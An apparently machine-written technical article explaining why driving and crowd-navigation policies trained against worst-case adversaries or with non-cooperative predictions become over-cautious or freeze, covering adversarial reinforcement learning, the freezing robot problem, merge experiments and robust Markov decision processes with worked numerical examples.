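# Over-cautious and frozen driving policies after training against worst-case traffic

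## What is a timid driving policy, and what is worst-case training?

A driving policy is the learned rule that turns what an automated car observes into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can train a policy in simulation against an adversary, which is a road user or disturbance trained to make the car do badly. The aim is to prepare the car for dangers that rarely appear in recorded traffic. Researchers have repeatedly reported that the car becomes over-cautious as a side effect.

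A car is standing at the end of a motorway slip road. Traffic in the left-hand lane is doing 30 metres a second (108 km/h), and ten-second gaps open now and then. If the car pulled out at the start of such a gap and accelerated at 3 metres per second squared, it would reach the speed of the traffic in ten seconds, with the next vehicle still 150 metres behind. Instead, it stays where it is through that gap and the next. Under rule 259 of the Highway Code, Britain's official rules of the road, joining drivers should give priority to traffic already on the motorway and match its speed to fit safely into the flow, but this car gives priority without ever joining.

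### Learning to drive from a score

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a map from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each step of a drive, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of those scores over the whole drive. Roughly speaking, the algorithm repeatedly lets the current policy drive to estimate its return, then changes the policy to increase that return.

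Policies train in simulation because they learn to avoid crashes partly by crashing. A typical recent set-up is ADV-0, the training system in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026). Its scenes come from real traffic logs. At first, the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (log replay) or use a simple model of how drivers follow the car ahead. The car being trained, called the ego vehicle, receives rewards for covering its route and keeping up its speed, and heavy penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

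A driving policy learns little about emergencies from ordinary traffic of this kind. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging hides rare failures even when the penalty for them is large. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 drives, at a penalty of 1,000 points, loses on average a tenth of a point per drive, which gives the learning algorithm almost no signal to learn from.

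### The worst-case objective

Worst-case training deals with this by putting the adversary into every drive, or into many of them. ADV-0 has the objective in its standard form:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi \in \Psi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, and $\psi$ for those inside the adversary.
- $\Psi$ is the set of permitted adversaries, which in ADV-0 means physically plausible ones.
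- $s_t$ is the state at time step $t$ (the road, the vehicles, their speeds), and $a_t$ is what the ego vehicle does in that state.
- $R$ is the reward for that step, and $T$ is the last step of the drive.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for slightly less.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random in the drive.

The inner part of the expression finds, for each policy, the adversary $\psi$ that gives it the lowest average return. The outer part then picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. Because the expression doesn't account for how often real drivers behave like $\psi$, the best policy by this measure can be to wait.

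The game is zero-sum, meaning the adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. If the policy earns reward for progress, the adversary therefore gains from delay as well as from collisions. Some of ADV-0's adversaries made the ego vehicle stall at an intersection without touching it. Many other driving systems are not strictly zero-sum and reward the adversary only for collisions.

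No computer can check every policy against every adversary, so the two take turns. The procedure comes from Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*:

1. Give both players random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Let the policy drive against it and improve for a fixed number of updates.
3. Freeze the policy. Run new drives with it and train the adversary on those, with the reward reversed.
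4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until neither changes much.

Ma and colleagues, for instance, updated the policy and the adversary five times each per round, for 4,000 rounds. The adversary has to keep learning because the policy can otherwise overfit to one opponent's behavior.

Ideally, training ends at an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing alone, but it often doesn't get there. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that the optimisation problem is badly shaped and its solution is typically hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes another difficulty for driving agents that learn together. Each agent's improvement changes the environment for the others, and training can oscillate. A timid policy produced by worst-case training may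 therefore be the true solution to the objective, or just the point where training happened to stop.

### From simulated walkers to hostile traffic

Pinto and colleagues were working on robots rather than traffic. They wanted policies that would still work when moved from simulation to reality, and they borrowed from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs for the most damaging disturbance within some bound. They saw that an error in the simulator, such as the wrong friction, acts on the robot like an extra force, so an adversary that learns to apply forces can stand in for errors that nobody has listed.

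Pinto and colleagues tested this on five simulated bodies, including a pendulum on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker whose feet the adversary could push. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On the four harder tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward on average than conventionally trained ones even with no adversary present, so worst-case training need not reduce performance in calm conditions. But the result depends on the adversary's maximum force, which is adjustable. At zero force, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and at the other extreme the adversary can always prevent the policy from completing the task.

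Researchers soon applied the idea to cars, at first without any traffic. Pinto and colleagues had compared the crudest kind of adversary to an instructor and a student fighting over a dual-control car, and Ma and colleagues tested something similar. Their ego vehicle kept or changed lanes on an empty, straight three-lane road while the adversary altered the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of the maximum. In the zero-sum version, they found that policies became too conservative and performed poorly. It is hard to know how much of the poor performance was due to caution, because their efficiency score combined speed, steering effort and lane position.

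*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses another car as the adversary. The researchers trained two driving policies in shared traffic, stopped updating them, then trained an adversarial driver with one reward for causing collisions and another for forcing cars off the road. More recent systems, including ADV-0 and the one in *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), start from recorded scenes and change what the nearby vehicles do next. The underlying game has barely changed since 2017, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the same max-min problem.

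### A definition that an experiment can test

A driving policy is timid if it gives up progress in ordinary traffic without reducing risk enough to justify it. Ordinary traffic means road users who behave as recorded or typical humans do and are not trying to cause a failure. Braking hard for an adversary that swerves into the lane is good driving, so the test for timidity has to take place after the adversary is removed.

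Suppose two policies drive the same routes in the same ordinary traffic. The conventionally trained policy covers 90% of its route on average, and the adversarially trained policy covers 80%. If they crash equally often, the second policy is timid. If the second policy crashes less, whether it is timid depends on how much progress people are willing to give up to avoid a crash.

Knox and colleagues have a way of making that price explicit. They compare a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Writing $G$ for the return of each, they look for the probability of success $p$ at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

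$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

If success scores 100, parking 0 and a crash −900, then $p$ is 0.9, and a car that crashes on one trip in ten breaks even with a parked one. That is a terrible reward function, but the published ones were worse. Of the nine that Knox and colleagues could analyse, seven scored a crash above staying parked. Even the most risk-averse of the nine would have scored driving above parking at 2,000 times the crash rate they estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The review covered reinforcement learning for driving in general and predates much of the adversarial work. Still, its results make an outsized collision penalty an unlikely explanation for timid cars across the field.

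A short test can also miss a real safety gain, so "no safer" often means only that the test didn't detect a gain. Ma and colleagues ran each policy for 500 drives, and zero collisions in 500 drives is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of about 0.6%, which would be far too high on a real road.

Human examiners already mark something close to timidity. In the official British guidance *Car driving test*, the fault is "undue hesitation", and its examples include not emerging from a junction when it is safe, driving well below the limit on a clear road, and waiting for someone who has clearly given way. In automated cars it takes several forms:

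- **Long headways.** Time headway is the distance to the vehicle in front divided by one's own speed. In *ARC* (2021), a policy trained against a fixed adversary kept an average headway of 21 seconds. The British guidance recommends at least two on faster roads in dry weather. At 30 metres a second, that is the difference between 630 metres and 60.
- **Refused gaps.** The car on the slip road is one case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe another: a car that changes lane only if everyone else could carry on exactly as before. They expect such a car to block traffic.
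- **Needless braking.** The car slows for a vehicle that is holding its own lane, or for one that has already stopped to let it through.
- **Full stops.** At the extreme the vehicle halts or dithers because every way forward looks unsafe. This is freezing, which roboticists first studied in robots moving through crowds.

### Justified caution and failed learning

None of these behaviours is timid in itself. When a car passes a parked van on a residential street, a child may be standing behind the van. Under rule 206 of the Highway Code, in *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, drivers should pass parked vehicles carefully and slowly for this reason. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 20 mph it stops just short of the child, but from 30 mph it hits the child at about 28 mph. Slowing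 from 30 to 20 mph over a 50-metre stretch adds roughly two seconds to the journey and makes passing the van much safer, even though there is almost never a child behind it.

If the same car stops on an empty motorway, in good weather and with nothing wrong, it gives up all its progress without avoiding any danger, because there was nobody to collide with. It also becomes an obstacle for the next driver. According to the revision guide *Rules for Motorways*, Rule 271 forbids stopping on the carriageway or a slip road except in an emergency.

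Most situations fall between the van and the motorway, and whether caution is timid in them depends on what a driver may reasonably assume about things out of sight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, also use the example of a hidden child. They would let the car assume a limit on how fast a hidden pedestrian can enter the road. They argue that without such limits a car could never pull out past a building at a junction, because an unseen vehicle could always be going fast enough to hit it.

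A car may also stand still because its policy never learned to drive. Policies crash constantly early in training, and Knox and colleagues note that if the collision penalty is heavy enough, the algorithm can correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous to use and then get stuck at not moving. Similarly, some policies in Ma and colleagues' adversarial runs failed early, never recovered and settled at low performance. Ma and colleagues listed this separately from excessive conservatism, which seems right. Many of their adversarially trained policies did worse than the baseline on both efficiency and safety, which they attributed to training converging on a poor solution.

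A reasonable first check is to test the policy on an empty road. A timid policy should hold its lane and reach its destination there, because it hesitates only around other vehicles, while a policy that can't drive will still fail. This test doesn't help with a policy so cautious that it stops everywhere, so researchers have to look at the training objective instead. If they can find a policy that moves and scores better against the worst adversary, the motionless policy had not finished learning. Otherwise, the objective may reward standing still.

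## What is the freezing robot problem, and how far does it carry over to roads?

Robots froze in crowds before anyone trained a driving policy against an adversary. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how, once a crowd becomes complicated enough, the robot's planner rejects every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. They traced this to the assumption that people will keep walking as if the robot weren't there. A driver trying to join solid traffic has a similar problem, because a gap may open only once another driver makes room.

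### Predicting people one at a time

Trautman (2013) sets out the full argument in his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. A typical planner repeats three steps several times a second:

1. Predict where each person will walk, using only that person's own past movement.
2. Score the robot's possible paths. A path costs more if it is long or likely to end in a collision.
3. Send the robot along the start of the cheapest path, then begin again with fresh observations.

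In symbols, the cost of a robot path $f^R$, given the observations $z_{1:t}$ so far, is

$$J(f^R \mid z_{1:t}) = \int c(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\; p(f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z_{1:t})\; df$$

Here $f^1$ to $f^n$ are the walks of the $n$ people, $c$ is the cost of the robot's path for one set of walks, and $p$ is the probability of that set. The robot's path appears in $c$ but not in $p$, so the planner assigns each set of walks the same probability whatever the robot does.

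Predictions also get less certain the further ahead they reach. A common method assumes that each person keeps a constant velocity apart from small random accelerations, so uncertainty grows until the next observation. Suppose the planner's estimate of a person's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres a second in each direction. Three seconds ahead, the predicted position has a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres. A region covering two standard deviations either side is then about 3.6 metres across, which is wide enough to block most corridors. In a crowd, these regions overlap, every path crosses at least one of them, and the robot stops.

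Some researchers tried to predict each person better by building more detailed models of individual walkers, and others held the uncertainty at a small fixed value, reasoning that the robot would soon replan. Trautman accepts that this works if the crowd is sparse enough.

### Why perfect prediction doesn't cure it

Suppose the planner knows in advance exactly where each person will walk. The average drops out of the formula, and the cost is just $c$ evaluated on the known walks. But the floor has a fixed area and each extra person uses up more of it, so the cheapest remaining path gets more expensive as the crowd grows. Trautman argues that this cost rises without limit, and that putting the uncertainty back can only make things worse. (Strictly, that second step holds on average: exact information can't hurt an optimal planner on average, though a vague prediction may get lucky in a particular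 crowd.)

"Perfect" has a narrow meaning here, because the planner fixes everyone's path before it chooses the robot's. If three people walk shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, their predicted paths leave no room between them, so the planner sends the robot around the whole group. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Real people usually move apart a little, and Trautman shows video footage of pedestrians doing so for someone coming the other way. A prediction that leaves out the robot's own movement can't include this response, however accurate it is about each person.

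Trautman also rejects the alternative of assuming that everyone will give way, because the robot would then plan as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's alternative was to predict the robot and the people together. They started with a Gaussian process for each person, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Here each curve is one possible walk across the room, and recorded tracks determine how straight and smooth a likely walk is. The robot gets a distribution of its own. Interacting Gaussian processes, or IGP, multiplies all of these together with a term that penalises closeness:

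$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\psi\prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z^i_{1:t}), \qquad \psi = \prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1-\alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right)$$

The index $i$ runs over the people and the robot, $d_{ij}(\tau)$ is the distance between two of them at time $\tau$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The distance $h$ sets the safety margin, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, if two paths coincide at some moment, their joint probability is multiplied by 0.01. At a distance of $h$ the factor is about 0.4, and at three times $h$ it is 0.99, so there is almost no penalty.

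The planner draws a random walk for every person and one for the robot, weights the whole set by $\psi$, and repeats this many times. The robot then takes the first step of its own walk in the most probable set. This lets the planner find paths that didn't exist when everyone's walk was fixed. For example, a set in which two people each drift slightly aside and the robot passes between them can score well, because small drifts are quite likely and near-collisions are very unlikely.

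If someone doesn't make room, the observations start to outweigh the model's assumption that they will, and the robot goes around them. This corrects the error as long as the robot is moving slowly enough to change course in time.

Trautman first tested a planner that models cooperation on ten crossings from a video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. The planner got a real pedestrian's start and destination and had to find its own way through the others. It took nearly the same routes as the pedestrians. A planner without cooperation took paths about 9% longer on average, usually around the outside of the crowd, and kept farther from people. But this was log replay, so the people in the video had made room for a human and couldn't react to the robot.

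### The cafeteria experiment

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports a test in a real lunchtime crowd at a California Institute of Technology dining hall. A wheeled robot about the size of a human torso, with a top speed of 0.3 metres a second, had to cross the six metres between the buffet and the pizza counter. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received the tracks of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Crowds reached about one person per square metre, which is shoulder to shoulder.

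An operator followed within a few metres. If the robot came within a metre of a person and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, the operator stopped it and counted the run as unsafe. Trautman's thesis applies the same rule to walls. The team collected 488 runs over about three months:

| Method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without cooperation | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| IGP | 89 | 25 (28%) |
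| IGP with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Reactive planner (straight ahead, or stop) | 80 | none, by design |
| Human with a remote control | 85 | none, by design |

The basic IGP planner did much better than the planner without cooperation, even though it had a cruder model of where each individual was heading. That supports the 2010 claim that modeling cooperation matters more than predicting individuals accurately.

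The threefold difference between 63% and 19% probably overstates the cooperative planner's advantage, because the two planners didn't face the same crowds. In the published counts, 59% of the runs without cooperation fell in the five most crowded bands, compared with 31% of the runs with the best cooperative planner. If the cooperative planner had faced the other planner's mix of crowds, with the same failure rate in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which is still half the other planner's rate. It also did better at every density up to about 0.8 people per square metre, above which nearly every run by either planner was unsafe. The operator's judgement may also have biased the comparison, because the operator knew which planner was running and the decision to stop the robot was partly subjective.

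Most of the failures in the table weren't literal freezing either. The planner without cooperation tended to make the robot creep along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough. The reactive planner did freeze. It predicted half a second ahead, discarded any speed with too high a chance of collision, and chose the fastest that remained. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and in effect waited for the lunchtime crowd to leave. It never had an unsafe run, so it would match the human operators if judged on safety alone.

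The planner without cooperation was fairly quick on the runs it completed. Trautman's explanation is that it mostly finished when the diners happened to leave a way through, so the completed runs were the easy ones. The 2013 paper reports that the best cooperative planner performed comparably to human operators at densities near one person per square metre. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), lowers that density to 0.8.

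### Later remedies, and a challenge from 2026

Later researchers mostly accepted the diagnosis but found other ways to keep robots moving. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) repeat the argument that perfect individual prediction isn't enough in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*. Their robot learns to coordinate through reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of cooperation. Its policy turns laser scans, the robot's velocity and its goal directly into a new velocity.

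Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) developed *Frozone*, a method that doesn't rely on people cooperating. The software identifies pedestrians who are closing in across the robot's path, predicts where they will be a moment later and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions. The robot then makes the smallest turn that avoids this zone, before it is boxed in. They report that freezing fell by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. They designed it for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and they agree that beyond some density freezing is hard to eliminate without human cooperation.

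A robot can also move with a crowd. *Dense Crowd Flow-Informed Path Planning* (Pruc, Zilberstein and Biswas, 2022) treats pedestrians as particles in a fluid and makes the robot's planner favour paths that follow the current. In simulations with 25 to 50 pedestrians, the robot came within half a metre of people less often than one with a conventional planner. So a robot in a moderate crowd can avoid freezing without a model of who will yield to whom. These results are consistent with Trautman's argument, which concerns what happens as the crowd keeps getting denser.

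Simulations are a weak test of crowd navigation, because simulated pedestrians may yield far too easily. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) found that one version of IGP had no collisions in a standard crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on the Zurich recordings. A learned planner that had been collision-free in its developers' simulations was also unsafe in 17% of runs on the recordings. The recordings overstate the risk, because nobody in them can yield to the robot. The true rate with live pedestrians could well be in between.

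The 2010 explanation is still standard, and *TASC* (2026), on service robots in crowds, gives it as background. The most direct challenge to the assumption that people will cooperate is *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026). In Michigan and Toulouse, 80 people, two at a time, carried blocks between tables in a cramped workspace while a robot kept crossing their path. The researchers kept the robot's planner the same and changed only how it predicted people's movements. Depending on the condition, the robot ignored people, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would move at constant velocity, used a neural network, or used a model of cooperative avoidance.

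The cooperative model did no better than the simpler ones. People often did not cooperate in return, which hurt the robot's performance. When the robot was more efficient, it often made people less efficient and less comfortable.

The study involved two people and a robot, not a dense crowd, so it doesn't test whether predicting each person's movement separately causes freezing. It also found that the usual measure of prediction accuracy was a poor guide to how well the robot navigated, which fits the older argument. It does undermine the idea that a planner can simply assume cooperation. This may apply to roads too, because most drivers, like the people carrying blocks to a table in the study, are trying to get somewhere.

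### Merging when there is no gap

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) explicitly connect the problem to roads in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*. In their simulation, four-metre cars move along the main road at about 5 metres a second, with some gaps shorter than 2 metres. The ego vehicle has to merge from a side lane and often can't fit unless another car slows down. A planner that uses only the priority rules and treats the other cars as moving objects will freeze.

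Each simulated driver has a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. The driver yields if the ego vehicle's time to the merge point is less than $c$ times the driver's own. Suppose the ego vehicle is three seconds from the merge point and the driver is four seconds from it. A driver with $c = 1$ yields because three is less than four, but a driver with $c = 0.5$ does not, because the ego vehicle would have to be less than two seconds away.

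The ego vehicle can't observe $c$, so it estimates it. For each nearby driver, the software predicts where that driver's car would be a moment later if the driver were yielding and if not, then compares both predictions with what happened. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the driver is cooperative, and gives the policy these probabilities along with the positions and speeds. Bouton and colleagues found that this policy performed better than one without the probabilities, and had fewer deadlocks than a planner that searched for a path while driving.

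Their training runs also produced a frozen car for a different reason. The policy earned 1 point for getting 50 metres past the merge and lost 1 for a crash, so sitting still scored zero. When they trained it in dense traffic from the start, it learned to stay in the merge lane, even though none of the simulated drivers were hostile and many would have let it in. It had probably fallen into the early-training trap that Knox and colleagues describe. Starting with lighter traffic and adding cars gradually fixed the problem. A policy that sits at a merge may therefore not have been trained against an adversary, and researchers who blame worst-case training need a conventionally trained policy for comparison.

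A policy doesn't need an explicit estimate of cooperation to get into dense traffic. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares a learned policy, which has no model of other drivers, with planners that optimise a short predicted future. With cooperative drivers, the planners succeeded in 23% to 36% of attempts, and the learned policy in at least 85%. The learned policy probably did better because the simulated drivers reacted to the ego vehicle during training, so it could learn what happens when a car edges forward. The paper also warns that this policy is not guaranteed to stay put when every action is dangerous.

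The results so far favour planners that allow for cooperation. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) is less one-sided. It varies both what the ego vehicle assumes about the driver coming up behind it on the main road and how that driver really behaves:

- **The driver won't yield, but the planner assumes cooperation.** The ego vehicle had to brake hard in over 65% of trials.
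- **The driver will yield, but the planner assumes no cooperation.** The ego vehicle did no worse than with the correct assumption. It even merged sooner, because it accelerated into the gap ahead of the other car.

In the second case, pessimism made the car more assertive. Its planner assumed no help from other people, so the car took a gap it could reach without any. This is like the case of the sparse crowd, where separate predictions do little harm. Pessimism about other people freezes a vehicle only if it can't get through without their help.

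The controller in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) estimates how cooperative each driver is, and it completed all 75 merges in simulations based on recorded motorway traffic. The success rate doesn't show how much the estimate helped, because a simpler controller might have completed many of the same merges.

### Indifferent pedestrians and hostile drivers

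Like the frozen robot, a policy trained against worst-case traffic doesn't account for the help that other people would give, but the two go wrong at different points.

The crowd planner's pessimism comes from predictions it makes while moving, so engineers can replace the predictor and keep the rest of the software, which is roughly what the cafeteria team did. After worst-case training, a driving policy's pessimism is in its parameters, which it learned from opponents it no longer faces, and there may be no separate predictor to replace. Another driver who slows down and leaves a space doesn't make the policy less cautious either, unless the policy met such drivers in training and learned to recognise them.

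The crowd planner predicts that pedestrians will walk the same way whatever the robot does, whereas an adversary in training responds to the ego vehicle in order to harm it. A policy trained this way became cautious by interacting with adversaries, so adding interaction to the model can't fully fix it. The policy would need experience of people who react helpfully about as often as real drivers do.

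Log replay resembles the crowd planner more closely than adversarial training does. The recorded cars never make room for the ego vehicle, so a policy trained only on replay could learn that other drivers never yield, even without an adversary. Many adversarial systems start from recorded traffic, so it is harder to tell whether their caution comes from the adversary or the replay.

The difference matters for the car on the slip road, which refused ten-second gaps. A planner that predicted each car separately, at constant speed in its own lane, would have found those gaps and could have taken one. The freezing robot problem explains why a car waits when there is no gap, but a car that refuses a large gap must have some other reason to treat it as dangerous, such as training against drivers who accelerate to close it. Whether waiting is then the best response depends on the payoffs.

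Roads differ from cafeterias in other ways too. Motorway traffic has right of way, unlike people in a lunch crowd, so drivers there yield as a favour and a planner has less reason to count on it. But lanes make prediction easier, because the uncertainty about a car grows mostly along its lane, while a pedestrian can turn in any direction.

Speed probably matters most. The cafeteria robot could stop from full speed in half a second, within about 8 centimetres, so it could move towards someone, see whether they made room and give up if they didn't. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 1.8 metres to stop from 5 metres a second, which still leaves room to edge forward and watch. From 30 metres a second it needs 64 metres, excluding reaction time. By the time a driver at that speed has shown that they won't yield, it may be too late to back out, and the consequences of a wrong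 guess are far worse than an operator having to press a stop button.

The comparison therefore works best for slow, dense merges, where another driver has to make the gap and a car can test at little risk whether one will. It is much weaker on a fast motorway. These crowd and merging experiments show that ignoring cooperation can freeze a vehicle, but none of them compared a policy trained against hostile drivers with one trained in ordinary traffic, so they don't establish that worst-case training causes freezing by the same mechanism.

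## Why can waiting be the correct answer to a worst-case opponent?

The car on the slip road may be waiting because waiting is the exact solution to the game its designers set up. If so, a better learning algorithm would only make it wait more reliably.

### One merge, with numbers

Suppose the car has to decide whether to enter a gap in front of another driver. If the driver yields, entering scores 10. If the driver speeds up and closes the gap, the cars collide and entering scores −100. Waiting scores 2, because the car still gets onto the road, but late. If $q$ is the probability that the driver closes the gap, the average score for entering is

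$$10(1-q) - 100q = 10 - 110q$$

This is more than 2 as long as $q$ is below 8/110, or about 7.3%. If real drivers close 1% of gaps, entering scores 8.9 on average, so a car that always waits gives up 6.9 points per merge. (Nobody would accept a real car that crashed on one merge in a hundred. A realistic crash penalty would be far larger and the threshold far lower.)

If an adversary that can do anything replaces the driver, it closes every gap the car enters, so entering scores −100 and waiting still scores 2. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if the car enters with probability $x$, its worst average score is $2 - 102x$, which is highest when $x$ is zero. A perfect learner therefore waits every time. The calculation doesn't use how often real drivers close gaps, so the answer would be the same if they did it once in a million merges.

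The car also has a safe option throughout, because waiting always avoids the crash. An adversary can therefore make a policy over-cautious without ever making a crash unavoidable.

The adversary doesn't have to keep attacking either. Once the car always waits, the adversary gets the same score whatever its closing rate, and any rate above 7.3% keeps the car waiting. This can make training unstable, because the adversary has no incentive to maintain its closing rate, so the rate may drift below 7.3%. If the car then tries entering again, the adversary relearns to close the gap, and the cycle repeats.

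### Changing what the adversary can do

Small changes to the adversary's powers can reverse the answer:

| Adversary | Worst score for entering | Worst score for waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on closing gaps | −100 | 2 | Wait |
| Closes at most 5% of gaps | 4.5 | 2 | Enter |
| Closes at most 10% of gaps | −1 | 2 | Wait |
| No limit, and can block the road | −100 | −20 | Wait |
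| Closes at most 10%, and can block the road | −1 | −20 | Enter |
| No limit, and never merging costs 150 | −100 | −150 | Enter |

Raising the adversary's limit from 5% to 10% makes the car switch from always entering to never entering, even though real drivers haven't changed. At 10%, the car gives up 6.9 points per merge in ordinary traffic, the same as after training against an adversary with no limit.

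By contrast, also letting the adversary block a waiting car makes the car bolder. The adversary can obstruct it until the attempt ends at −20, which is bad enough that the car will accept a 10% risk of a crash, though not a certain one.

In the last row, never merging (−150) scores worse than crashing (−100), so the car forces its way into a gap that the adversary is likely to close. In ordinary traffic this policy would average 8.9 points, the same as a sensibly confident one, so you couldn't detect the problem from its average score.

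In practice, a waiting car repeatedly decides whether to merge, and the penalty for waiting accumulates. If the penalty is $c$ points a second and the discount factor per second is $\gamma$, waiting forever has a total penalty of $c/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a penalty of half a point a second, the total is 50, and a car facing an unrestricted adversary keeps waiting. At 1.5 points a second, the total is 150, and the car forces its way in. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 instead, the total at the same rate is only 30, and the car waits again. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that most algorithms take longer as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Engineers may therefore lower $\gamma$ to save computing time and unintentionally make the car more likely to wait.

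### Choosing the worst case afresh at every step

The general theory of such problems starts from the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and a probability for each possible next state. In a robust Markov decision process, those probabilities are known only to lie within some set, and the policy has to do well under the worst probabilities in that set.

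Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently developed much of this theory. They were concerned with estimation error, not hostile opponents. Small errors in probabilities estimated from limited data can ruin a policy, so they built the sets from statistical confidence regions.

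In the merge example, designers using this approach might watch 40 drivers. If none of them closed a gap, the designers could be 95% confident that the true rate of gap-closing was below 7.3%, and the robust choice would be to enter. If the crash penalty were 100,000 points instead of 100, the threshold for entering would fall to 0.008%, and they would need to watch about 37,000 drivers without seeing one close a gap.

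This kind of robustness can require only a fairly small loss in ordinary performance. Iyengar tested it on simulated problems about when to stop a random process, using 95% confidence sets. The robust policy scored about 15% lower than the ordinary policy under the estimated probabilities, but more than 2.5 times as high in the worst case. He attributed this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states.

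Both theories rely on an assumption called rectangularity, which Iyengar adapted from the economists Epstein and Schneider. It means that the adversary's choice at one step doesn't restrict its choices at any other. Formally, the full set of possibilities $\mathcal{P}$ is a product of separate sets, one for each state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

The value of a state is then

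$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

For each action, the formula finds the probabilities $p$ that give the lowest total of immediate reward $r$ and discounted future value, then picks the action whose lowest total is highest.

Iyengar proved that this value depends only on the current state. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the payoff depends only on where the process ends. At the step before, the adversary's options and everything that follows depend only on the current state and action. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so information from the past can't improve the policy's guarantee.

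Iyengar shows how the rectangularity assumption can go wrong using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one in three, but a rectangular adversary can use a different urn at each stage. It first assumes that all 60 unknown balls are green, which gives a one-in-three chance that the ball isn't green. It then assumes that all 60 are blue, which gives a ball that isn't green a one-in-three chance of being red. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-nine chance of red, which no single urn could produce.

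The formula also lets the adversary see the car's move before responding. It chooses the worst result for entering and the worst result for waiting separately, so it can close the gap on a car that enters and block the road for a car that waits. In a weaker version, called s-rectangular, the adversary commits to one behaviour per state before it sees the action, and the best policy may have to randomise, as Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. Suppose the adversary must prepare either to close the gap, leaving a waiting car with 2, or to block the road, leaving an entering car with 10. The car then does best by entering one time in six, which guarantees an average of −15, compared with −20 if it always waits.

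### When is it worth edging forward?

People who are unsure whether they can merge often edge towards the lane and watch the other driver. Suppose the car can do this for a 1-point penalty. The other driver then either drops back or closes the gap, and the car decides whether to enter. Suppose also that the adversary can make drivers close at most 20% of gaps.

Under rectangular uncertainty, edging forward loses a point and gains nothing, because a driver who drops back in response can still close the gap at the next step with a probability of 20%. Entering after this friendly reaction therefore scores $10 - 22 = -12$, minus the point already lost. The car does best to wait, which scores 2 points, although it learns nothing about the driver.

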